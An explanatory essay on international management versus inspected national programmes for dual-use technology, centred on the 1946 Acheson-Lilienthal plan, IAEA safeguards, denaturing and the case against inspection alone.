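# International management or verified national programmes: two ways to govern dual-use technology

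## Two ways to govern a technology with peaceful and military uses

A uranium enrichment plant raises the proportion of one isotope, uranium-235, in uranium. The same machines can produce uranium with a few per cent of uranium-235, which fuels power stations, and uranium with about 90 per cent, which is used in atomic bombs. A state that builds such a plant for electricity therefore acquires much of what it would need for a weapon, and its neighbours will want some assurance about what the plant is for.

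Governments have argued over two main ways to govern a technology with peaceful and military uses. An international body can own or run the plant, or the state can keep it and let outsiders inspect it. Diplomats at the United Nations debated this choice from 1946 to 1949 without reaching agreement. National ownership with inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna later became the normal arrangement for civilian nuclear power. The same choice has come up again over biological research and advanced artificial intelligence.

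### From ore to fuel, and from ore to bomb

Reactors and bombs both start from uranium. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), a study by five consultants to the US State Department, identified uranium as the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, can also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start from. Controlling uranium therefore means controlling the raw material, which gives the problem definite boundaries.

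Enrichment is one of two routes from ore to bomb material. A plant that has enriched uranium for reactor fuel has already done most of the work of reaching bomb grade. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The agency counts uranium as "high enriched" from 20 per cent uranium-235 upwards. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a typical grade for reactor fuel, a plant that lost none of the seven would have to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238. Going on to 20 per cent would mean removing another 140. Going from 20 to 60 per cent would take about 23 more, and from 60 to 90 per cent about four. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and a count of atoms is only a rough guide to effort, but the proportions are roughly right.

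That is why a stock enriched to 60 per cent alarms other governments. *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme* (Massoud, 2026) reported their view that Iran had no civilian justification for enriching 440 kg of uranium to that level. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that one bomb could be made. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. Iran's stock contains about 264 kg, roughly ten times that amount.

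Plutonium is the other route to a bomb. It occurs in nature only in traces, but every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes some, because uranium-238 atoms capture neutrons and then decay into plutonium-239. The plutonium is inside intensely radioactive spent fuel, and a bomb-maker cannot use it until a chemical plant has separated it out, a step called reprocessing. The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg.

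The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming the workshops and all the non-nuclear components are ready. Plutonium or high enriched uranium metal would take seven to ten days, pure compounds such as oxides one to three weeks, spent fuel one to three months, and low enriched uranium three to twelve months.

Only the last stage, making the bomb itself, is purely military, and it is the hardest to detect. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) judged secret bomb manufacture "almost impossible" to detect as such, since the workshops are small and have no distinctive features. Any control therefore has to start earlier, at the mines, enrichment plants and reactors that a civilian industry also needs. Barnard and colleagues concluded that if a state merely promises not to make bombs, other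 states have only its word to rely on, because most of the activity they could observe would look the same whether or not it kept the promise.

### What counts as dual-use

A technology is dual-use when its materials, equipment or knowledge serve both peaceful and military purposes. The European Commission and US federal regulations define the term roughly this way, by what an item can do. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, a volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, contrasts this with definitions based on the user. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 National Academy of Sciences report, identified the problem as techniques that some people use for human betterment and others misuse for terrorism. Researchers at the University of Maryland broadened the concept to include research that causes harm by accident.

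The choice of definition affects what anyone can check. An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample but has no comparable test for intent. Definition by item was mostly adequate for the nuclear debate, but it is less clear that it is adequate for biology.

### From declaration to ownership

Suppose a state has built an enrichment plant and says the plant will make only reactor fuel. Outsiders could have anything from paperwork about the plant to control of it. Most of the terms for the steps in between come from the UN Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states whose 1946 report set out what each kind of control would involve.

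The lightest form of oversight is declaration, in which the state reports that a plant exists, what it is for, and how much uranium goes in and comes out. IAEA rules now require a state to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build, and later the plant's layout and the form, quantity and flow of its nuclear material. Outsiders learn what the state reports but make no decisions about the plant.

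Under inspection, outsiders examine the site and its records. In the Commission's account, they test the scales, repeat some of the measurements and watch the points where material enters and leaves. They may also survey the country from the ground and the air for plants the state has not declared. At the enrichment plant, they could check whether the product is enriched to 4 per cent or 60 per cent and whether the material matches the records, and ask for an explanation if it does not. The owner still decides how to run the plant.

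Under a licence, outsiders decide whether a plant may operate and on what conditions, such as a ceiling on enrichment or an approved design. The Commission treated licensing as giving more or less control depending on its terms, so its place in the middle of the range is approximate. A licence that requires only accounts, for example, is hardly more than a declaration.

Supervisors work at the plant every day alongside its managers. They can require a design that makes theft difficult, set rules for how staff run the process, or stop the machines for a full count of the uranium. The Commission saw no sharp line between inspectors, supervisors and managers, because inspectors who may tell a plant how to operate are close to being supervisors, and supervisors who intervene often enough are close to being managers.

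Under international operation, an international body makes the plant's daily decisions. The manager answers to that body, which sets the level of enrichment and knows what the plant is making because its own staff run it. Delegates in the 1940s called this "managerial control". As the Commission noted, it usually goes with ownership, but a state could keep title to a plant that the international body runs.

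An owner also makes the larger decisions, such as whether to build the plant, in which country, and who receives the product. Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority with such powers in a study usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the officials who chaired the work. The Authority would have owned and run operations like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the wartime American sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium.

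International management means that an international body owns or operates a dangerous activity. The alternative is the verified national programme. Verification is the whole process of judging whether a state keeps an agreement, and inspection is one of its tools, along with declarations, measurements and any other information. The two approaches overlap more than the diplomatic dispute suggests, because an international owner still has to search for secret plants outside its own sites. Barnard and colleagues called inspection a vital component of any system.

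The Commission placed enrichment plants near the strictest end of its range of controls, concluding that only an international agency running the whole plant could watch it closely enough. For uranium refineries, an earlier stage, it thought inspection was enough, provided that inspectors had unrestricted access and could shut the plant for stocktaking. A well-run refinery could keep the error in its yearly inventory to about one per cent of the material it took in. The enrichment plants of 1946 were vast and held large amounts of uranium at every grade, and nobody could strictly account for the uranium-235 between input and output. They also lacked the radiation that helps protect the material in a reactor from theft.

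It also held that, even with much better measurement, the "inherent danger" of the operation would still require international management. The accounting problem arose from the instruments and plants of the day, and better instruments could remove it. They would not settle the question of inherent danger, which is a judgement about how little time would separate a diversion from a weapon. Much of the later disagreement is about which of these reasons matters more.

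International management does not remove every risk. A state can send in troops to take an international plant on its territory. The Commission called this seizure and doubted that any technical measure would stop a government intent on aggression. It could only list ideas for later study: spreading the plants across several countries, keeping stocks low, and perhaps arranging to damage a plant before anyone could capture it.

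Verification has a different limit, which is that inspectors can report what they find but must leave the response to others. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot give absolute assurance. It aims for credible assurance and hopes that the risk of early detection will deter violations. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for not cooperating fully with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Murphy and Irish, 2026, *US and allies push IAEA board to report Iran to UN Security Council*). A year later, inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were seeking a board resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, which would be the first such report in twenty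 years.

### Bans, export controls and monopolies

Several other policies are also called control. A ban on the weapon forbids one use of the plant's product and may leave the plant itself unchanged. In June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention against possessing, producing or using nuclear weapons. Measures to ensure that states complied would come only afterwards, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control*. Until then, the enrichment plant would have kept running under its national owner, with no outsiders present. A ban on the technology itself would close the plant and end its production of reactor fuel. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that the policymakers and scientists of the 1940s rejected such a ban because it gave up the technology's benefits.

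Export controls restrict what a state can buy from abroad. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a set of exporting states, keeps one list of nuclear materials, reactors and specialised plant, and another of dual-use equipment that could make a major contribution to a bomb. Its members can refuse a sale or make it conditional on IAEA inspection. This can slow a state that wants to build an enrichment plant, but it doesn't let them see inside a plant the state has built with its own parts. Export controls also tend to become less effective as precise equipment becomes common. Robert Rosner, in his preface to the American Academy volume, observed that what counts as high precision today will soon be ordinary, and that a well-funded terrorist group could now afford a workshop of extremely precise machine tools.

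Monopoly by a single state looks a little like international ownership, since one owner holds all the dangerous plants, but the two differ in whom the owner answers to. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* provided for US government control of the production, ownership and use of fissionable material. Congress oversaw the programme, and other states had no say in it and no right to inspect it. The American, British and Canadian leaders had already stated, in a joint declaration of November 1945, that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons. Barnard and colleagues thought this was perhaps the declaration's most controversial claim, because many people believed that other countries lacked the industry to follow. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than four years after the declaration.

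### Dates, 1945–1949

- 6 and 9 August 1945: the United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- 15 November 1945: the United States, Britain and Canada issue their joint declaration in favour of international control.
- December 1945: the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers, meeting in Moscow, agree on a UN commission for atomic energy.
- 24 January 1946: the UN General Assembly creates the Atomic Energy Commission.
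- 28 March 1946: the State Department publishes the study by Barnard and colleagues, a date recorded in the Department of State's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946).
- 14 June 1946: the Commission meets for the first time, and Bernard Baruch presents the American plan.
- 19 June 1946: Gromyko presents the Soviet proposal.
- 31 December 1946: the Commission sends its first report to the Security Council; the Soviet Union abstains in the vote.
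- 11 September 1947: the Commission issues its second report, *The international control of atomic energy* (1947).
- 1948: debate continues without agreement.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.

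## International management: the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946

Five consultants drew up the plan for an Atomic Development Authority in about seven weeks in early 1946. The Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had organised American science during the war, General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the project that built the bomb, and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee wanted the facts established before it recommended anything, so on 23 January it appointed the consultants as a board under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The board's physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The other three were company executives: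 Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. Oppenheimer was the key author of the plan, according to Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes.

The board at first expected only to list the alternatives and the strengths and limits of each. After visiting the plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, Barnard and the other members agreed on a single plan, offered as "a place to begin". According to the historical timeline *Liminal 1946* (2013), they submitted the plan in secret, and it leaked before the State Department published it.

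### Six criteria for a workable plan

The consultants had concluded that inspection could not by itself make national atomic industries safe. They then wrote down what a workable plan would have to do:

1. Reduce the job of enforcement to a manageable size.
2. Give clear danger signals, early enough for other states to act.
3. Provide security if it worked, and leave a nation "such as the United States" relatively secure if it collapsed.
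4. Develop the benefits of atomic energy as well as policing the dangers.
5. Adapt to new dangers as the technology changed.
6. Be international, and reduce rivalry between states over the dangerous work.

The second criterion probably did most to shape the plan. If states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine must still trace the ore and judge what the owner intends to do with it before identifying a violation. But if only an international body may mine uranium, any other mine breaks the agreement as soon as it opens. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They applied the same reasoning to reactors that make plutonium, so a state would break the agreement by starting to build one, whatever its purpose.

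The fourth and fifth criteria explain why they wanted the authority to develop atomic energy as well as police it. They thought anyone able to recognise a new route to the bomb would not want to spend their time auditing other people's accounts, but might join an organisation that also designed reactors and looked for medical uses of radiation. They pointed to the airlines, which had attracted able young people because the business was growing.

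Governments had already considered putting airlines under international ownership for a similar reason, since an airliner could carry bombs. At the Geneva disarmament conference in February 1932, the French war minister, André Tardieu, proposed internationalising civil aviation and placing heavy bombers at the disposal of the League of Nations. The conference ended in 1934 without a treaty. At Chicago in 1944, Australia and New Zealand proposed an international authority to own and fly the aircraft on the world's main routes. Most other governments refused, and the convention they signed left airlines in national hands. Many countries had airlines to lose by then, but nobody had a commercial reactor in 1946, which ought to have made atomic energy easier to put under international control. Ozga (2001) argued in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a doctoral thesis based on the negotiating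 records, that governments were more willing to accept control because they did not yet appreciate what they would be giving up.

### The line between dangerous and safe

Making an atomic bomb requires obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and building the weapon. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it could be used for any one of these steps, either as built or after "subtle alterations". A uranium mine therefore counted as dangerous even though its owner would still need an enrichment plant and a bomb factory. The consultants made an exception for quantities that were small compared with the amount needed for a weapon.

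Much of what the Acheson-Lilienthal report called safe depended on denaturing, which means mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. The report's lists of safe and dangerous activities were roughly as follows.

| Activity | Who would carry it out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | The Authority | Supplies the raw material |
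| Enriching uranium | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it | The Authority | Makes bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority | Leads directly to weapons |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | States and private bodies | Contributes nothing to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | States, under licence | Too little fuel, and too little power to make much plutonium |
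| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | States, under licence and some supervision | A diverted load of fuel is two or three years away from a few bombs |

The consultants were least sure of the last row, a case they described as "more marginal" than the others. They had in mind industrial-scale power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. To turn the fuel of one such station into bombs, a state would have to shut it down, clean the fuel of its radioactive waste products, remove the denaturing isotope in a fairly large plant, and build weapons factories. The consultants thought outsiders would notice, but they still wanted some supervision of the stations' design and operation.

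States would also depend on the Authority for their fuel, which could only be made in plants classed as dangerous. The consultants estimated that for every kilowatt a safe reactor produced, a dangerous reactor would have to generate about one kilowatt while making the fuel. About half of the world's atomic power would therefore be an international monopoly, and states could not start generating the other half for several years, until the Authority had built up a stock of fuel.

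### What the Authority would do

The Authority's first task was to take control of the world's uranium and thorium by buying or leasing the deposits. Its geologists would survey continuously. They would need access to various countries, but the consultants thought existing geological knowledge might limit this from the start, and hoped the need would shrink as the surveyors ruled areas out. The Authority would keep the right to return to any region if new knowledge made it interesting again. It would also run the mines and refineries, own the stockpiles, and sell by-products such as vanadium and radium through normal commercial channels. This was stricter than the plan the UN Atomic Energy Commission reached in December, which left refineries to inspectors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does not resolve how to compensate the owners, or which mines to open when the world did not need all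 of them.

The Authority would also build and run the enrichment plants and the plutonium reactors. The reactors would give off a great deal of heat, and the consultants had to decide what an international body should do with a power station inside a national economy. They suggested that the Authority hand over the electricity as it left the station, or deliver steam, and let the host government decide who got the power and on what terms. Countries would be chosen for these plants on strategic grounds, though the host could pick the site. The safe power stations could go to the highest-bidding countries, presumably those short of coal, oil and hydropower.

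The Authority would lease out the fuel for national reactors. A state that wanted a research reactor would send its design to the Authority, which could suggest improvements, issue a licence and supply denatured fuel. The conditions for a power reactor would be stricter. It could have no openings through which an operator could load extra uranium or thorium, and it might need structural parts of iron or lead that nobody could remove. Because the Authority would still own the fuel, its staff could enter the building under the terms of the lease.

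Much of the inspection would be a by-product of other work. Scientists from the Authority would visit research reactors both as colleagues and as inspectors. Its engineers would often visit power stations, mainly to give advice. The consultants believed that these visits would reveal more than a direct attempt to inspect. That is plausible for an operator who wants the advice, but less so for one with something to hide. Later practice was different. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, observed that the IAEA's inspectors were professional inspectors rather than researchers. Except for raw materials, Barnard and colleagues did not foresee any systematic or large-scale inspection. They thought a secret programme running from mine to bomb would be too vast for any state to hide.

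The consultants did provide for cases where the Authority suspected secret activity. For example, its engineers, who would know how much electricity an enrichment plant uses, might notice a large, unexplained demand for power in a region where the Authority had no leased fuel and no right to survey. The Authority could take its evidence to an international body such as the International Court. If the judges found a prima facie case, they might ask the state to admit the Authority's staff. The consultants liked this procedure because it intruded so little on national sovereignty, but they admitted that it raised "a host of questions". One is what happens if the state refuses, since the Court could only ask. Another is delay, which would give anyone hiding equipment time to move it. In his version of the plan, Baruch asked for free access. Ozga found that officials working on the later UN scheme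 were also wary of warrants, partly because other governments would take any challenge to a request as a sign of guilt.

### If a host state seized the plant

The consultants did not think the Authority could defend an enrichment plant against the host country's army, since a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They relied instead on what they called a strategic balance, in which the Authority would distribute its plants and stockpiles so that no country would gain much by seizing those within its borders.

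If state A seized the Authority's enrichment plant on its territory, every other government would know at once that A was seeking bombs. State B could then seize the similar plant on its own territory. The consultants estimated that A would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war, and B could use that time to arm itself or attack. A would have given up its secrecy without gaining an immediate advantage. Nuclear Policy 101 concluded that enforcement under this plan ultimately depended on a willingness to go to war. The states most at risk would arm themselves using the Authority's plants in their region, and the others would be expected to fight the violator.

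The year is the weak part of this argument. It refers to bombs in militarily important numbers, and a first bomb could come sooner. If A finds bomb-grade metal in the building and has workshops ready, it might need only the seven to ten days the IAEA estimates. The consultants knew that stocks mattered, and wanted the Authority to keep them small and, where it could, denatured or at low concentration. But A also has the plant, which it could use to remove the denaturing isotope. In April 1946 the State Department (1946) published a statement by twelve scientists and engineers from the wartime project, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, who estimated that this would take one to three years if a state had to build a separation plant first. If the plant was ready to operate, as it would be for a state that had just seized one, they spoke only of "some months".

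Equal plants would have given A and B roughly equal amounts of uranium-235, but not equal security. Suppose each has enough for one bomb, but A's engineers have designed and tested weapons while B's have only run an enrichment plant under international managers. A might have a bomb in weeks, while B would still be working out how to make one. Barnard and colleagues recognised this difference, and counted as part of the American monopoly a large body of skilled people and experience that could come only from making weapons. Acheson's committee expected the United States to hand over its knowledge of bomb construction last. The consultants therefore assured their American readers that, if the plan broke down while it was being put into effect, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which seems unlikely to have reassured the Soviet government.

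In the seizure case, a lead of a few months could matter because neither side has any bombs at the start. The first to finish a few would have a period in which nobody could strike back in kind, and differences in know-how would matter most then. Nuclear Policy 101 cites the economist Jacob Viner, who in November 1945 disputed the common belief that whoever struck first with atomic bombs would win. He argued that if the victim's own bombs survived, the attacker would face retaliation, and fear of it might prevent the attack. This is a good argument when both states already have bombs.

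The consultants' long-term answer was to share the knowledge, so that once the plan was in full operation, they wrote, there would be no more secrets about atomic energy. This would have narrowed the gap between states by bringing all of them closer to being able to build a bomb. Distributing the plants would have had the same effect. In 1946 the plants they knew about were in the United States, and the strategic balance required the Authority to build others in countries that had none, including, in any serious version, the Soviet Union. The consultants promised that none of "the major powers" need feel insecure, but not every small state would get a plant, and those without one would have had to trust their allies. On the whole, the balance looks like a reasonable protection among a few states of similar technical skill, but when the consultants proposed it, one state was far ahead of all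 the others.

### Whether uranium was scarce enough to control

The plan asked for so little inspection because the consultants expected to control the raw material almost completely. Barnard and colleagues said that uranium was fairly abundant across the world and that prospectors would find many new sources, but they thought rich ore was rare and occurred only under very special geological conditions. If so, the Authority's geologists would have a limited number of places to watch. Control of thorium would make up for small leaks of uranium.

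Some Americans doubted this from the beginning. Wu recounts that Fred Searls, a mining engineer who advised Baruch, did not believe the sources could be managed. Mining companies lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and one executive warned him that it would upset wages and that managing so many nationalities would be difficult. John Hancock, another of Baruch's advisers, raised the probably better objection that a country would never give up a mine its economy relied on if uranium was only a by-product.

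Hancock's case is a more serious problem for the scheme than a political refusal. The red light works only if an unauthorised uranium mine can be recognised as one. A gold mine is legal, and it looks the same from outside whether or not the owner also recovers uranium from the crushed rock. South African gold mines began to do this on a large scale in the 1950s. At such mines the Authority would have had to check what an owner did inside a lawful business, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

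The geology also proved unfavourable. Wu noted that in the years after the negotiations, prospectors found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. According to Ozga, the scientists of the time knew that low-grade ore was common but thought that only a revolution in extraction would make it useful for weapons, whereas extraction turned out not to be very difficult. She concluded that an international authority could not easily have controlled all the places where a state might produce uranium, and so could not have given other states much confidence that no secret programme existed. A mine outside the Authority would still have been illegal wherever it was, but finding it would have taken a much larger search than the consultants planned for, with inspectors in more countries and for longer.

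### What became of denaturing

Denaturing attracted more attention in 1946. Time magazine called the consultants' short passage on it the "heart & soul" of the plan and said that only a handful of insiders knew how denaturing worked. The consultants could not explain it because it was secret. They had written that no method then known could make an effective bomb from denatured material, and that developing one would take a very large scientific effort, if it was possible at all.

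Within two weeks of publication, General Groves had called together twelve scientists and engineers, and the State Department issued their statement on 9 April. They denied that anyone had proposed to rely on denaturing alone. They explained that the added isotope behaves chemically like the explosive one, so separating the two takes a plant like the one at Oak Ridge, though smaller. They also disclosed that in some cases denaturing would not entirely prevent a weapon but would make it much less effective. They still expected denaturing to be helpful.

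This hope failed for plutonium. The denaturing isotopes were plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which build up in fuel left in a reactor for a long time. They release neutrons spontaneously, and in a simple bomb these neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, so that the bomb blows itself apart with a small yield. Nuclear Policy 101 describes designs that got round the problem, such as a hollow core, or a core hung inside a gap so that the surrounding metal gathers speed before it strikes. Weapons scientists had thought of these designs before the first test in July 1945 but considered them too risky for the first bombs. American tests in the late 1940s showed that they worked. Ozga quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who advised the British in May 1946 that it was "by no means impossible" to devise a way of detonating denatured plutonium. The IAEA now treats all plutonium as directly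 usable in a weapon unless it is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238.

For uranium the idea was sound within limits. Diluting uranium-235 with enough uranium-238 makes it useless in a bomb, and ordinary power-station fuel is denatured in this sense, but the protection lasts only until somebody enriches the uranium again. In 1946 enrichment required an enormous factory, and the consultants thought it probably always would, although they warned that this was "not a law of nature". Uranium-238 also turns into plutonium in a reactor, so a reactor burning denatured uranium would make some plutonium from the denaturant itself. The consultants passed over this problem when they said that safe power reactors would make no new bomb material as long as nobody added uranium or thorium.

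Baruch told the United Nations in June 1946 that the public had overestimated denaturing, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission allowed for it only if it proved feasible. Wu found in 1972 that nobody had demonstrated it in practice after twenty-five years.

In June 1946 a British official worked out what would follow if denaturing were useless. The memorandum, which Ozga quotes, keeps the line between dangerous and safe activities in theory, but leaves little more than "operations on a research scale" on the safe side. The Authority would take over the power reactors in the last row of the table, and with them the half of the industry that the consultants had wanted to leave to states and private firms. Present rules draw the line elsewhere. Nuclear Policy 101 points out that states may now enrich uranium, separate plutonium and run any kind of reactor, subject to inspection.

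Barnard and colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to change, and gave the Authority the job of redrawing it. Moving an activity to the safe side would be easy, because the Authority would only have to issue licences. Moving one to the dangerous side would mean taking working power stations away from governments that had paid for them and come to depend on their electricity. Barnard and colleagues asked how the Authority could withdraw an activity from national hands after a new discovery, but left the answer to whoever drafted the charter.

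## The argument that inspection alone would fail

Like most people who had thought seriously about the bomb, the consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would give security. Under the usual proposal, governments would promise not to make atomic weapons, keep their own mines and reactors, and admit inspectors to check that they kept the promise. Barnard and colleagues studied what this would involve and unanimously rejected it. They objected to inspection as the only restraint on national industries that were otherwise free to grow, though they accepted it as part of a larger scheme.

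A committee of the wartime bomb project, chaired by the chemical engineer Manson Benedict, supplied much of the technical case. Its members included the physicists Luis Alvarez and Philip Morrison. The consultants concluded from its reports that every stage between the ore and the bomb needed some control, since no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The controllers would need a large and expert staff, a research programme of their own, and as much knowledge of each operation as the people who ran it. The consultants thought an agency that could only inspect would never meet those conditions. They gave five main reasons, some better than others.

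### Peaceful and military work look alike

A nuclear power reactor makes plutonium as well as electricity. Engineers load the uranium, run the reactor and extract the plutonium in much the same way whether they want it for fuel or for bombs. Oppenheimer's *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) described the technology needed for atomic power as "largely sufficient" for making weapons.

An inspector who finds the reactor running and plutonium in the store has therefore found nothing illegal. To prove a violation, the inspector would have to show how ministers intend to use the plutonium, perhaps years later. Barnard and colleagues thought it far easier to discover a prohibited operation than to show that someone was misusing a lawful one.

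If an agreement required all plutonium to stay in storage, inspectors could check compliance by measuring it, without having to judge anyone's intentions. This would depend on accurate measurement of nuclear material, and in the 1940s accuracy was poor. Ozga cites one plant where the material unaccounted for each month came to between 1.1 and 2 per cent of the flow. If a hypothetical plant with the same error rate processed 100 kg of uranium-235 a month, between 1.1 and 2 kg would be unaccounted for each month. That would add up to between 13 and 24 kg in a year if the errors all ran the same way. The upper figure is nearly enough for a bomb by the IAEA's measure. Most of the missing uranium would probably be stuck in pipes, lost in waste or wrongly measured, but an inspector could not easily tell this from theft.

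A careful operator could also exploit the losses. Once inspectors expect a loss of 2 per cent, an operator who reduces it to 1 per cent can go on reporting 2 and keep the difference. A high loss would not prove diversion either. The British pointed out during the UN talks that a plant with heavy power costs might accept greater losses to save money overall.

Better instruments reduce this problem, and to that extent the premise is weaker now. But they do not help against a state that breaks no rules. Such a state could build up a large stock of plutonium for future power stations, with every gram accounted for, and then leave the agreement. Inspectors could not report the stock as a violation, because the agreement would permit it. Barnard and colleagues expected governments to expand their industries partly as a military reserve, and Ozga compares this with what analysts now call a virtual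 arsenal, the capacity to produce weapons at short notice.

The case against inspection is therefore stronger for breakout than for diversion, but even breakout has a possible remedy other than international ownership. A treaty could cap each country's plutonium stock, and a state that exceeded the cap would be in violation whatever its reasons. The consultants did not test this possibility because they compared their plan with national industries that had no such limits.

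### Rivalry as a motive to cheat

Barnard and colleagues called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty". Two states that do not want bombs might sign the agreement in good faith and run reactors under inspection. State A still cannot be certain that State B is not hiding some plutonium. A few bombs used without warning might decide a war, so A's generals ask for a small secret programme as insurance. B's generals ask for the same, because they reason the same way or have noticed what A is doing.

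Barnard and colleagues thought that a ban on using reactors for weapons might itself encourage cheating. They did not explain why, but presumably a hidden bomb gives the greatest advantage when nobody else has one. They also expected competition for uranium to produce sharper rivalries than the existing competition for oil.

This argument is partly circular. A's fear depends on how likely B is to get away with cheating. If inspectors would probably catch B, A has a good reason to wait, and so does B. The spiral of suspicion starts only if inspection is already weak, which is what the consultants were trying to prove. They have to show that weakness from their other premises before they can argue that suspicion would make it worse.

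A monopoly would probably not end the rivalry either. A and B would still have armies, allies and disputed borders, and each could still suspect the other of hiding a plant. They would also have new things to compete over, such as where the international plants went and whose citizens managed them. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, wondered whether the plan could be used to open up Soviet society. According to Wu, Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think an agreement on atomic energy could settle the basic political quarrel. Oppenheimer held a similar view by 1948, writing that close collaboration on atomic energy was unlikely to succeed without comparable cooperation in other fields.

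A narrower version of the premise survives these objections. A state with its own enrichment plant is closer to a bomb than a state without one, and its rivals know this. They have less time to find out what it is doing and respond, even if its intentions are good. Inspectors cannot remove this reason for fear by reporting that everything is in order.

### Keeping up with the technology

Inspectors can look only for things they would recognise. In 1946 an inspector trained at Oak Ridge would have searched for an enormous building with a huge supply of electricity. A government that had discovered a more compact way to enrich uranium would have had strong reason to conceal it, and the inspector might have walked past the building without recognising it. Barnard and colleagues concluded that a control agency had to be at least as inventive as anyone trying to evade it, and they did not believe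 a police force could be.

They were right about the technology. Over the next few decades, several countries developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium in far smaller buildings with a small fraction of the power. Inspectors who kept looking for copies of Oak Ridge would have missed them.

It is less clear that the agency had to own the industry to keep up. An inspectorate can have its own laboratory and hire people who have designed plants. The Soviet proposal of June 1947 left atomic energy in national hands, but according to Ozga, its control commission would have done research as well as inspections.

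The consultants' best answer would probably have been that operating a plant teaches people things they could not learn in a laboratory. Someone who has run an enrichment plant for five years knows which losses are normal and which excuses are false. But an agency could gain this experience by running one or two plants, without owning them all. Ownership would also be of limited use against a new process, because scientists who were hiding a discovery from inspectors would hide it from the Authority's engineers too.

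The consultants and the British Atomic Scientists' Association also disagreed about who should do research on atomic explosives. The consultants wanted the Authority to do it because they thought it dangerous for the controllers not to know what weapons were possible. The Association, whose argument Ozga records, thought the danger lay in applying the results. It would have let others do the research if they worked openly and had no unsupervised access to dangerous amounts of material. On this view, states could share the work of watching for new weapons, and the Authority would not need to be better informed than everyone else.

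### Three hundred inspectors for one plant

The largest plant at Oak Ridge used gaseous diffusion. Workers pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, each of which let the lighter uranium-235 pass slightly more easily. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a nationally run plant of this type would need 300 inspectors for there to be "any real hope" of preventing diversion. They did not show the calculation. A diffusion plant runs day and night, so 300 inspectors working in four shifts would mean about 75 on duty at a time.

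The inspectors would check people as well as meters and accounts. They would question employees of any rank and keep track of where scientists and technicians worked, probably including students. The consultants expected this to be as obnoxious to Americans as to anyone else. Factory owners would worry about their industrial secrets. Governments might tolerate having their good faith questioned in a meeting of diplomats, but they would find it harder to accept foreigners questioning it every day among their citizens. Sooner or later an official would bribe or threaten an inspector, or an inspector would accuse an official of doing so.

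The consultants also doubted that good people would take the job. They thought its rewards "pathetically inadequate" for such dreary work, and feared that it would attract the kind of men who had joined the prohibition squads, which enforced the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s.

These are reasonable worries, but international management would not remove most of them. A diffusion plant needed thousands of workers. If the Authority brought them from abroad, the host country would have thousands of foreigners with special privileges instead of 300. If it hired them locally, most of the staff would be citizens of the state best placed to seize the plant, and somebody would have to watch them. The consultants wanted staff from many countries, which would have left the Authority with some of each problem.

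The consultants expected less friction outside the plants. If the Authority controlled nearly all the uranium, its inspectors would have little reason to visit ordinary factories, and most citizens would never meet an inspector. This expectation depended on the belief that uranium was easy to control, which turned out to be wrong.

Some people in the 1940s thought inspection was still worth pursuing even if it required a large resident staff. *International Control of the Atomic Bomb*, an essay from the period, proposed putting scientists of several nationalities in every plant that produced atomic energy to supervise the daily work. States would probably have to agree to limit the number of plants. If they also destroyed the existing bombs, the essay argued, people might feel as safe as they had before Hiroshima.

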